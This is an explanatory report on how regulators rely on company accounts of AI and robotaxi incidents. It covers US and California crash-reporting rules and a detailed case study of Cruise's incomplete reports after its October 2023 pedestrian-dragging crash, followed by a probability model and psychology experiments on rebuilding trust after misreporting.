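# Restoring regulator trust after a company misreports AI safety incidents

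## What must companies report about AI incidents, and what counts as misreporting?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system, meaning software and hardware that does the whole task of driving within set conditions. When a robotaxi crashes, the company must usually report it to government regulators, who use the report to judge whether the cars are safe enough to stay on the road, but these reports are sometimes wrong. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Much of the dispute afterward was about what Cruise had told officials about the crash. Carmakers, an aircraft manufacturer and a British utility have faced similar disputes. Newer laws extend reporting duties to developers of general-purpose AI models.

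Misreporting is giving a regulator a false, incomplete, misleading or late account of an incident, whether or not on purpose. Such cases can also involve a technical defect, which is a fault in a system's design, software or hardware that makes it unsafe, but either can occur without the other. A company may report every detail of the crashes of a car with a serious defect, or file a misleading report about a crash that its car did nothing to cause.

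### Why regulators depend on the company's account

After a robotaxi crash, the company holds most of the evidence, including the camera footage, the sensor logs and the software that controlled the car. Police at the scene have a stopped vehicle and perhaps some witnesses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, explains in its public guide to the crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that automated driving systems tend to have advanced equipment for recording data and sending it automatically to the company, so their makers can generally report crashes quickly and in great detail. Before 2021, the agency's sources of timely crash notices were limited and varied by manufacturer.

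Driver-assistance systems are a harder case. A "Level 2" system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, and many record little about what the system was doing. The manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. A company with good telemetry can therefore report more crashes than a rival because it knows about more of them.

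NHTSA compares companies' filings with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice of 26 May 2026 on the future of its reporting rules. Several commenters on those rules wanted some independent check on what companies submit. NHTSA declined, arguing that verification would slow down reports it needs while the evidence is fresh. It added that it investigates some incidents itself and does not rely entirely on self-reporting. The argument for speed is fair, but without verification, officials in the first days after a crash are often working from an account that only the company can check.

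### Who regulates a robotaxi in California

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not license vehicles before sale. The agency's main powers apply afterwards, when it can demand information, investigate possible defects, oversee recalls and seek fines. There is not yet a federal standard for how an automated system must drive. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reported in July 2026 that NHTSA planned to write tests of "behavioral competencies" and aimed to finish them before the end of President Trump's term. Until the tests are ready, the agency deals with individual incidents through recalls and enforcement.

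A robotaxi company in California needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. Either agency can stop the service by suspending the permits it issued.

The California DMV gained new powers in 2026 under rewritten rules, which it announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver in the car and then without a driver before it applies for commercial deployment. The DMV can also impose targeted restrictions that stop short of taking a whole fleet off the road. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous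 vehicles from state freeways* that in November 2026 the department barred the cars of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard".

The same rules add to what companies must tell the state. Police in San Bruno pulled over a driverless car for an illegal U-turn and found that they could not cite anyone under state law. Since July 2026, an officer can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary. The DMV also collects more data on collisions and miles travelled. A company may therefore report one event to several agencies, on different forms and by different deadlines, and one report can omit a fact that another includes.

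### The federal crash-reporting order

The main federal duty comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. NHTSA issued it under a statute that lets the agency require any person to file reports or answer specific questions. The order applies only to listed companies that make vehicles or driving systems or operate automated fleets, not to individual car owners. The list had 106 companies in May 2026.

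NHTSA defines reportable crashes broadly. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a "crash" as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that touched nothing still counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between two other vehicles. The driving system must have been in use at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A shorter window would miss cases in which the software created the danger and the driver took over moments before the collision. Tesla uses a window of only five seconds in its public safety statistics, according to a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June.

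The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice", which can come from a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit as well as a signal from the car. The company must report even if it disputes the allegation or has not confirmed it. NHTSA wanted to leave companies little room to judge whether an event qualifies.

Each report includes basic data and a narrative. The form's instructions call for the narrative to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", as quoted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a settlement signed in September 2024. The company must therefore describe what the car did after the impact.

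The deadlines have changed since the Cruise crash in October 2023. The middle column below follows the order in force at the time, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). All periods are in calendar days.

| Event | Rule in October 2023 | Rule since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report within 1 day, updated report on day 10 | Report within 5 days |
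| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Same 1-day and 10-day reports, if the person was involved in the crash | Report within 5 days, if a vehicle struck the person |
| Air bag deployment only | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Tow-away only | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days for automated driving systems; no report for Level 2 |
| Lesser crash, automated driving system | Report by the 15th of the next month | Same date, but some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less are exempt |
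| New material information | Update by the 15th of the next month | Same date, for the more serious crashes and nine listed fields |
| Nothing to report | Monthly report saying so | No report |

The 1-day and 10-day reports required the same information. NHTSA (2021) explained that the early report gave the agency prompt warning and the later one gave the company time to fill in the form properly. The 2023 order also required an update by the 15th of the month after any month in which the company received new material information. A company that had already filed its 10-day report and learned a new material fact on 20 October had until 15 November to report it. Anything it knew before the tenth day belonged in the 10-day report. People often speak of a "30-day report", and Cruise's own lawyers used the term, but the 2023 order set no 30-day deadline.

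The 2025 amendment shortened the list of crashes that companies must report. A company no longer has to file a federal report if, for example, another car bumps its robotaxi at a red light, causing $800 of damage and no injuries. NHTSA said that reports of minor crashes rarely gave it anything to act on. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the reporting order but objected to the new exemptions and said the amended version did not meaningfully address underreporting.

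The rules did not change in 2026. In a May notice, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to extend the order's clearance under federal paperwork law for three years, kept the order in its current form, and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up of the agency's work dated 19 November, lists no amendment to the order. In the May notice, NHTSA also turned down requests to collect data on fleet mileage and near-misses. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, those facts alone do not trigger a report, so a company that files nothing has not broken the order. Markey and a fellow senator, Richard Blumenthal, see this as a dangerous gap, because crash counts without mileage cannot show whether one fleet is safer than another. NHTSA responds that the order is an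 early-warning system for defects and was not built for comparing companies.

### Five ways to misreport

Under the order, failing to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" can lead to penalties. It is useful to divide such failures into five types, each shown here with an invented example.

- Omission: a report describes a shuttle hitting a cyclist and stopping, and leaves out that it then reversed into the bicycle.
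- False statement: a company writes that a safety driver had taken control before the impact, when the log shows the software still steering.
- Wrong classification: a company files a driverless van's crash as one involving driver assistance.
- Lateness: a lawsuit on 1 March tells a company that a crash put someone in hospital, and the company first reports the crash on 15 April.
- Failure to correct: engineers find that a filed report understated the car's speed by 15 miles per hour, and nobody tells the regulator.

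Omission is the hardest of these to spot, since every sentence in the report may be true. An official can check a false statement against a log, but can't check for a missing fact without already suspecting it. No report can include everything, so what matters is whether the missing fact was material, meaning that it could have changed the regulator's judgement or decision. NHTSA accused Cruise of such an omission, asserting that the company knew of the dragging and left it out of two reports.

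Misclassifying a driving system can now keep some crashes from being reported to NHTSA. If a crash results in a tow-away and nothing more serious, a company must report it within five days if an automated driving system was in use, but need not report it if the system was Level 2. NHTSA says that companies filing under earlier versions of the order sometimes labelled automated driving systems as Level 2 and the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the data.

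Companies may ask NHTSA to treat the narrative as confidential business information, and the senators' letter says that only Tesla does so routinely. This makes outside scrutiny harder, but it does not mislead the regulator, because NHTSA still receives the full text.

### Error, carelessness and deceit

Some mistakes in early reports are unavoidable, and the order allows for them. A company that lacks a piece of information must send what it has, explain the gap and update the report later. If it discovers an error, it should contact NHTSA as soon as possible. For example, a company that first lists injuries as unknown and then reports a broken arm in an update is using the process as intended.

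A company is careless when it could have checked the facts and did not, for instance when the employee who drafts the narrative never watches the video. The federal rules are fairly lenient about this. A company must pass on new information it receives, but under NHTSA's guide it need not seek more. Robotaxi operators have less excuse than most companies for missing facts because, as NHTSA notes, their vehicles record so much. NHTSA expects only 4 per cent of five-day reports on automated driving systems to need an update, against 9 per cent for Level 2 systems.

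Deceit requires that someone knew the truth and intended to keep it from the regulator. The order's warning about civil penalties does not mention intent, so a careless report can violate the order just as a dishonest one can. Intent matters more under criminal law. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks Comments on Criminal Penalty Data Collection*, a person who corrects an improper or omitted report can still avoid criminal penalties under certain conditions, and NHTSA expects about one such filing a year.

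An account can also move from one category to another without any change in its wording. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith made this argument about Cruise's statements to the press in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. Whatever the company knew when it first described the crash, it later decided not to update that description, and in Smith's view the failure to correct it became intentional at some point. By the same reasoning, if the people responsible for a report filed with an agency learn that it misleads and leave it in place, their failure to correct it is intentional.

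### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Regulator trust here means a regulator's willingness to act on what a company tells it without checking every statement. Some such trust is unavoidable. NHTSA, for example, expects more than 9,000 filings a year under the order and cannot investigate them all.

After the crash, Cruise spoke of rebuilding public trust, and the law firm it had hired to review its conduct wrote of a need to "restore trust and credibility". Smith objected that both phrases imply Cruise once had the trust it wanted back, and that they confuse perception with behaviour, because "there is a difference between being trusted and being trustworthy". Smith preferred to ask what Cruise must do to earn trust.

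The first half of that objection is stronger for the public than for regulators. California's agencies had given Cruise permits and relied on what it told them, so there was trust to lose and possibly to restore. The second half holds for regulators too. Trust is an attitude of the agency, while trustworthiness depends on how the company behaves, so either can exist without the other. An agency may rely for years on a company whose reports leave things out because nobody has compared them with the video. It may also keep doubting a company that has since repaired its reporting, because an outsider may not be able to tell an honest report from a carefully incomplete one.

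## What did Cruise fail to tell regulators after the October 2023 crash?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise began contacting regulators about three hours later, but it did not mention the dragging in its briefings the next day or in its first two written reports to NHTSA.

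Most of the public record comes from the company. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with officials and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyze the crash, and it published both reports in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview any regulators, so their side of each meeting comes mainly from their orders and sworn statements.

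### The crash

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at Market Street. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her without braking. The Nissan's driver later fled.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timings and speed graphs. The main events are listed below, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

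| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and speeding up |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; it is now doing about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
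| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

### Why the car moved with her underneath

Exponent treated the collision and the dragging as separate problems. It thought the car might have been unable to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. To miss her completely, the car would have had to command braking the instant she landed in its lane.

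Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, finds more fault with the car. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted that the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian would meet, but it did not allow for a collision between them. The criticism of the car's speed is strong, since a slower car would have had more time to react. The point about braking is weaker because no real system reacts instantly, although braking even slightly earlier would probably have reduced her injuries.

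The dragging is harder to excuse. After the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software tracked her only intermittently. Just before the second impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected only her raised leg. The collision software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classed the impact as a side collision. Exponent identified this mistake as the root cause of what followed. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to look for a stopping place in the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on.

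Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. The car behaved as programmed, and the defect lay in the design. Cruise's collision software assumed that anything it hit other than a vehicle might be a person, but it could still move the car after a collision without waiting for a human to check. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise chose this design because it had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stalled and blocked traffic. This is a guess, since the published analysis is heavily redacted and gives no reason for the choice except a wish to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

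A camera on the car's left side had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. Cruise recalled the system in 950 vehicles that November.

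### What Cruise knew by the next morning

People working for Cruise saw signs of the dragging that night. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and photographed the trail. Remote operators in Arizona had connected to the car within seconds. In notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later, one operator described bumps that "you could see and hear", and another recalled the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview these operators. Apart from the contractor's pictures, it found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew on 2 October of the dragging. Koopman points out that this finding covers only employees, not contractors.

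Staff at headquarters were working from a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. More than 200 employees joined an online "war room", where the discussion became almost entirely about correcting the press.

The full 45-second video, with nine camera views, was ready at 2:14 a.m. on 3 October, but employees received the link only at 6:28 because the system sent no alert until it had processed all of the car's other data. By then Cruise's director of systems integrity had worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, and had posted this to the war room at 3:45. Managers discussed it at a 6:00 meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45, before Cruise's first briefing to officials.

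The senior leaders also considered correcting what Cruise had told the press, but decided against it. Communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise's leaders believed they owed regulators a fuller account than they owed the media, but their briefings to regulators that day did not meet even that standard.

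### What each agency saw and heard

| Officials | Briefing on 3 October | Video shown | Did Cruise discuss the dragging? | Full copy received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m., online | Incomplete | No | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| California DMV | 11:30 a.m., partly in person | Disputed | No | 13 October |
| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | None | No | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire | 3:30 p.m., online | Full video, several times | Yes, when asked | Watched it in the meeting |

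NHTSA had more or less asked about the dragging in an email before the meeting. It requested details of how the car moved before and after the impact, and asked whether the car or its remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was under it. Cruise's team expected to be asked why the car had moved again, which was listed as the "biggest issue" in the notes from their preparation. They chose to play the full video so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything.

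The plan failed because the director of systems integrity was sharing his screen over a poor home connection, and the video kept freezing or going blank. Two people who attended said he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. His colleagues did not describe the part that was missing. When someone remarked, probably about the rescue, that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, nobody from Cruise said that the car had done this. Afterwards a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the complete version. The agency learned of the dragging from that version, and on 16 October it opened a preliminary investigation into this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians.

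Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what the DMV saw an hour later. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the DMV saw the whole video at least once, though with glitches, but one shared the DMV's recollection. A forensic search of the computer did not resolve the disagreement. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video but that officials may well have missed the end. On 13 October, Cruise showed a different recording, and a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. This gives Quinn Emanuel's account some support, but Cruise could have opened the right file and lost the picture before it showed what happened after the first stop.

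Nobody disputes that Cruise failed to mention the dragging to the DMV. Two employees recalled a remark that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", but an official could know that term and still not guess that a person was under the car.

The DMV depended heavily on this briefing. Cruise did not file the state's narrative crash form because it had concluded that the form applied only to cars on testing permits, and this car was running under a deployment permit. Cruise's head of government affairs emailed the DMV's director a summary that morning, but it also omitted the dragging. On 10 October the DMV asked for complete nine-camera footage by midnight. Cruise waited until the 13th, then played a nine-minute recording from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. It uploaded the full video only after officials insisted. Three days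 later, officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol told Cruise that it had misled them.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) heard about the crash from a phone call to one of its analysts. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), issued on 1 December, ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions. According to the analyst's sworn account in the ruling, the caller said that the car had stopped immediately, and he did not offer a video. The caller remembered offering one, and Cruise's internal messages from 10 October support his account. The commission requested information in writing on 5 October, with a deadline of 19 October. Cruise replied on the last day with the video and a written description that mentioned that the car pulled over but not that the woman was underneath it.

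On 24 October Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The CPUC called this misleading. Accounts of the phone call differ, but the CPUC received the full video only after formally requesting it, 16 days after the call.

The city officials learned of the dragging because the video played without interruption and they asked to see it again. A fire department official noticed the car stop and then move. After up to half a dozen viewings, someone asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. Koopman adds that these officials had more practice analysing crashes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and one described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". The city had no power over robotaxi permits, so the only officials who clearly understood that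 day what had happened could not act on it.

### The reports to NHTSA

The technical problems that disrupted the meetings did not affect Cruise's written reports. The federal form asked for details from before and after the crash, and the people filling it in had several hours to check what they wrote.

The paralegal who drafted the 1-day report told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft to two lawyers and the communications director for approval. The edits included replacing "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car with "deflecting" and removing a line about the lack of damage to the car, but nobody discussed whether to add the dragging. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after NHTSA had received the video.

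Cruise let the same paralegal decide alone whether there was anything new to include in the 10-day report. He asked colleagues for updates on the incident, and on the pedestrian in particular. One replied that there were none, meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there was no news about the incident either. He checked the company's incident database and filed the report on 10 October, stating that there were no updates. Four days earlier, *Forbes* had published a city politician's claim that the car had dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

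The dragging first appeared in the update Cruise's lawyers called the 30-day report. General Motors had urged Cruise to look again, and Cruise's chief legal officer, who had not reviewed the earlier reports, asked for this one to be complete and accurate. A Cruise lawyer thought the change was unnecessary because a recall notice would cover the same facts. After more pressure from General Motors, Cruise added a sentence saying the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". Cruise filed the report on 3 November, ten days after California suspended its permits.

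Some employees said they understood the form as a notice that a crash had occurred, so they did not think it had to cover what the car did afterwards. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the instructions, as did the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system but was on holiday when the crash happened.

### Why nobody volunteered the fact

Cruise normally briefed regulators by showing them a video and answering their questions. Employees said that the video would "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel called this approach fundamentally flawed, and the DMV briefing shows why. Officials had to notice the most important fact, the dragging, for themselves, on a bad connection and in footage that some of them found too distressing to watch closely. If they missed it, they had no reason to ask about it, and the Cruise team took the lack of questions as a sign that it could move on.

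Cruise's campaign to correct the press made this worse. The company had good reason to point out that early reports had left out the Nissan. However, the same argument shaped its talking points for officials, who heard a great deal about how the crash began but nothing about the dragging. Cruise had settled on its account before headquarters knew of the dragging, and did not revise it after learning more.

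Quinn Emanuel also found that there was "no captain of the ship". Cruise tried to show the video at four meetings, an early one with an adviser to the mayor and later ones with NHTSA, the DMV and the city agencies. Different teams prepared for different meetings, and the director of systems integrity was the only employee who attended all four. Cruise's chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. Shortly after noon, engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the car's movement after the impact. A call to NHTSA and the DMV that afternoon would have corrected the record, but nobody made one. The leaders disbanded the war room that evening, less than 24 hours after the crash.

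Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise for making a paralegal mainly responsible for its federal reports, with little oversight from lawyers. This lack of oversight is a good explanation for the 10-day report, which nobody reviewed, but a less convincing one for the 1-day report. Koopman points out that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director both approved the 1-day draft, and notes from that morning's preparation for NHTSA attribute the phrase "biggest issue" to the deputy general counsel.

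### The DMV's two grounds for suspension

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment. Under the CPUC's rules, this also ended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* lists regulations that support two separate complaints.

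The DMV suspended Cruise's testing permit partly because of how the car behaved. The DMV must suspend a testing permit immediately if a company's practices make that necessary for the safety of people on public roads. It reasoned that a car that drives on with a person underneath may be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. The crash happened under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV thought the company's test cars might have the same weakness.

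The DMV also based its suspension of Cruise's permits on what the company had left out. For the deployment permit, it relied on a rule against misrepresenting safety information about a company's autonomous technology. For the testing permit, it used a rule covering any act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV argued that Cruise's failure to mention the dragging on 3 October was itself a danger, because it hindered the department from judging promptly whether the cars were safe. This argument did not require the DMV to prove that Cruise had meant to deceive it. It also did not depend entirely on which video Cruise had played, since Cruise had said nothing about the dragging in either case.

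### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge while the company meets conditions, including paying a fine.

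Quinn Emanuel relied mainly on how Cruise handled the full video. Employees chose it over shorter clips for the briefings, and the NHTSA team prepared to answer questions about the dragging. Cruise sent the file to NHTSA the same afternoon and played it to city officials, who might well have told the DMV. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would give one regulator the evidence while trying to hide it from another. It also heard secondhand accounts that employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging, including a remark that "we dodged a bullet". It reasoned that relief after a meeting does not prove a plan to deceive beforehand. That is fair, but the relief does suggest that somebody knew the DMV had missed the dragging and did not point it out.

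Federal prosecutors concentrated on the written report. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the form specifically required post-crash details, but Cruise omitted the dragging from its 1-day report and did not correct the omission in its 10-day report. The prosecutors acknowledged the technical failure in the meeting and the video sent that afternoon, but treated neither as a substitute for an accurate report. They also had the results of an investigation by the FBI and the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Their announcement does not name anyone who decided to leave the dragging out, and because Cruise settled, no trial tested intent. The charge is also broader than concealment, since intent to influence the investigation is enough.

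The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Quinn Emanuel's best evidence of good faith concerns the meetings, where a bad connection explains much of what went wrong. It does not explain the report Cruise filed hours later, after one of the lawyers who received the draft had noticed that the video shown to NHTSA had cut out too early. But that lawyer also expected NHTSA to watch the complete video, which suggests the lawyer was not trying to hide what it showed. The published evidence is consistent with Cruise preferring not to raise the worst fact and relying on others to find it. Quinn Emanuel did not regard that as an intent to mislead, but Cruise later accepted criminal responsibility for the report.

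The California Public Utilities Commission forbids companies to mislead it, and it holds that a company can break this rule by omitting essential facts, whatever its intent. The commission therefore did not need to decide whether Cruise meant to mislead it.

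## Why does misreporting damage trust more than a technical defect?

A technical defect reveals one hazard to a regulator. The video of the October 2023 crash showed officials that a Cruise car could hit a person, misjudge where she was and drive on. They could ask how often that might happen, take the cars off the road and insist on a fix. The omission from Cruise's reports, unlike the defect, gave officials a reason to doubt what the company had told them about its other crashes. Cruise had left out the worst fact about this crash, so it might have left out similar facts about others, and the agencies had relied on those other accounts when they judged the cars safe enough to drive.

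This is an argument about evidence. It does not depend on officials feeling betrayed, though some of them probably did.

### How one omission changes the reading of other reports

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a company conceals bad facts. An honest company leaves a material fact out of 2 per cent of its reports by mistake, while a concealing company leaves one out of 60 per cent. The regulator picks one report, checks it against the full evidence and finds that a material fact is missing.

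Imagine 1,000 companies like this one. Fifty of them conceal and 950 are honest. If the regulator checks one report from each, it will find omissions at 30 of the concealing companies and 19 of the honest ones. So of the 49 companies with an omission, 30 conceal:

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.019) ≈ 61 per cent

Honest companies sometimes file bad reports by mistake, but in this example a concealing company is 30 times as likely to file one. A single bad report therefore raises the chance that the company is concealing incidents from 5 per cent to 61 per cent.

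Suppose the company has 100 earlier reports on file that nobody has checked. Before the discovery, the regulator should have expected about five of them to lack a material fact. Afterwards it should expect 37 or 38, even though the reports themselves have not changed. That figure is an average, since a concealing company would have about 60 such reports on file and an honest one about two. The regulator does not know which kind of company it is dealing with, or which reports are incomplete, so it must either check them all or stop relying on them. It has to discount the company's next report in the same way.

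When a company fully describes a serious defect in its car, the regulator may become much more worried about the car but slightly more confident in the company. If an honest company's report is complete 98 per cent of the time and a concealing company's 40 per cent, a report that passes a check for completeness lowers the chance of concealment from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how often honest companies leave things out. The next table varies that rate and keeps the other assumptions fixed.

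| Honest company's omission rate | Chance of concealment after one omission | Expected omissions in 100 unchecked reports, before | Expected omissions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 3.5 | 51.9 |
| 2% | 61% | 4.9 | 37.5 |
| 5% | 39% | 7.8 | 26.3 |
| 10% | 24% | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| 20% | 14% | 22.0 | 25.5 |

If honest companies accidentally leave something out of a fifth of their reports, one omission is weak evidence of concealment and hardly changes how the regulator should read a company's earlier reports. This is a poor defence, though, because a company that says its staff often omit material facts by accident is conceding that the regulator should have expected 22 bad reports in every 100 all along. The review that Cruise commissioned put the company in roughly this position. It described muddle and weak supervision, which makes deceit less likely but also makes every other report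 from the same office harder to rely on.

The model crudely gives every report the same chance of an omission, but a company that conceals facts would presumably do so when they are worst. Many accurate reports about scraped bumpers are therefore weak evidence of how it would describe a dragged pedestrian. An honest company is also less likely to forget to mention that a car dragged someone than to forget a second dented door. Both points make a serious omission stronger evidence of concealment than it is in the example, especially when more than 100 employees had heard about the missing fact beforehand.

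However, a regulator that had already checked 50 of the company's reports and found them complete should treat one omission as a slip, because on these numbers a concealing company would almost never have passed 50 checks. A regulator also should not count two omissions separately if they have the same cause. Multiplying the odds again for a second omission would raise the probability of concealment from 61 per cent to 98 per cent. But the same paralegal prepared both of Cruise's incomplete reports, so the second was not fully independent evidence.

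An omission is more suspicious when someone other than the company reveals it, because an honest company that spots its own mistake will usually correct it. According to the review that Cruise published, the California DMV complained that it learned only from another government agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian.

The arithmetic makes the old reports look just as bad whether the company concealed incidents or was careless. But motive matters for what the regulator should do next, because having a second person read each report can help a careless company improve, while a dishonest company can hire that person and keep misreporting. Psychologists have tested whether people make this distinction when they decide whom to trust.

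### Experiments on incompetence and dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter raised an accusation that the applicant, in her last job, had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. She was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough in one version and of understating the gains on purpose in the other. The error was the same in both, so the experiment separates a failure of competence from a failure of integrity fairly cleanly.

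A pilot study with 71 students measured their opinions of a job candidate on seven-point scales, just before and just after she was accused of either ignorance or deliberate understatement. Willingness to hire her fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when the accusation was ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 when it was deliberate understatement, which seems to support the idea that dishonesty does more damage. However, the students' willingness to make themselves vulnerable to her, which is closer to what most people mean by trust, fell by 1.48 points in both versions. The immediate damage from the two accusations was more alike than the usual summary of this research implies.

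The main experiments tested how the candidate's response to the accusation affected people's willingness to hire her. In the first, with 200 students, she either apologised and took responsibility or denied the accusation, and the students never learned whether it was true. When she was accused of a mistake made through ignorance, they were somewhat more willing to hire her if she apologised (4.56) than if she denied it (4.22). When she was accused of acting deliberately, they were more willing to hire her if she denied it (4.45) than if she apologised (3.57).

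Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people interpret single events. Capable people sometimes do bad work, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology can persuade others that it will not recur. But people assume that honest individuals almost never cheat, even when cheating would benefit them, which matches the top row of the table above. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence that someone is dishonest, and later honest acts do not cancel it, since a dishonest person also behaves well when someone is watching.

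The second experiment, with 444 students, is the more useful one for this subject because the truth came out. After the interview the students read a ruling from the state accountancy board that found the applicant either guilty or innocent. These are the average ratings when it found her guilty:

| Accusation | Her answer | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax rules | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 |
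| Did not know the tax rules | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Understated the gains on purpose | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Understated the gains on purpose | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 |

An applicant who had only been ignorant, but denied it, received the same integrity score as one who had cheated. Her false denial turned a problem of skill into a problem of character. This is the closest laboratory parallel to a company that misreports a software fault.

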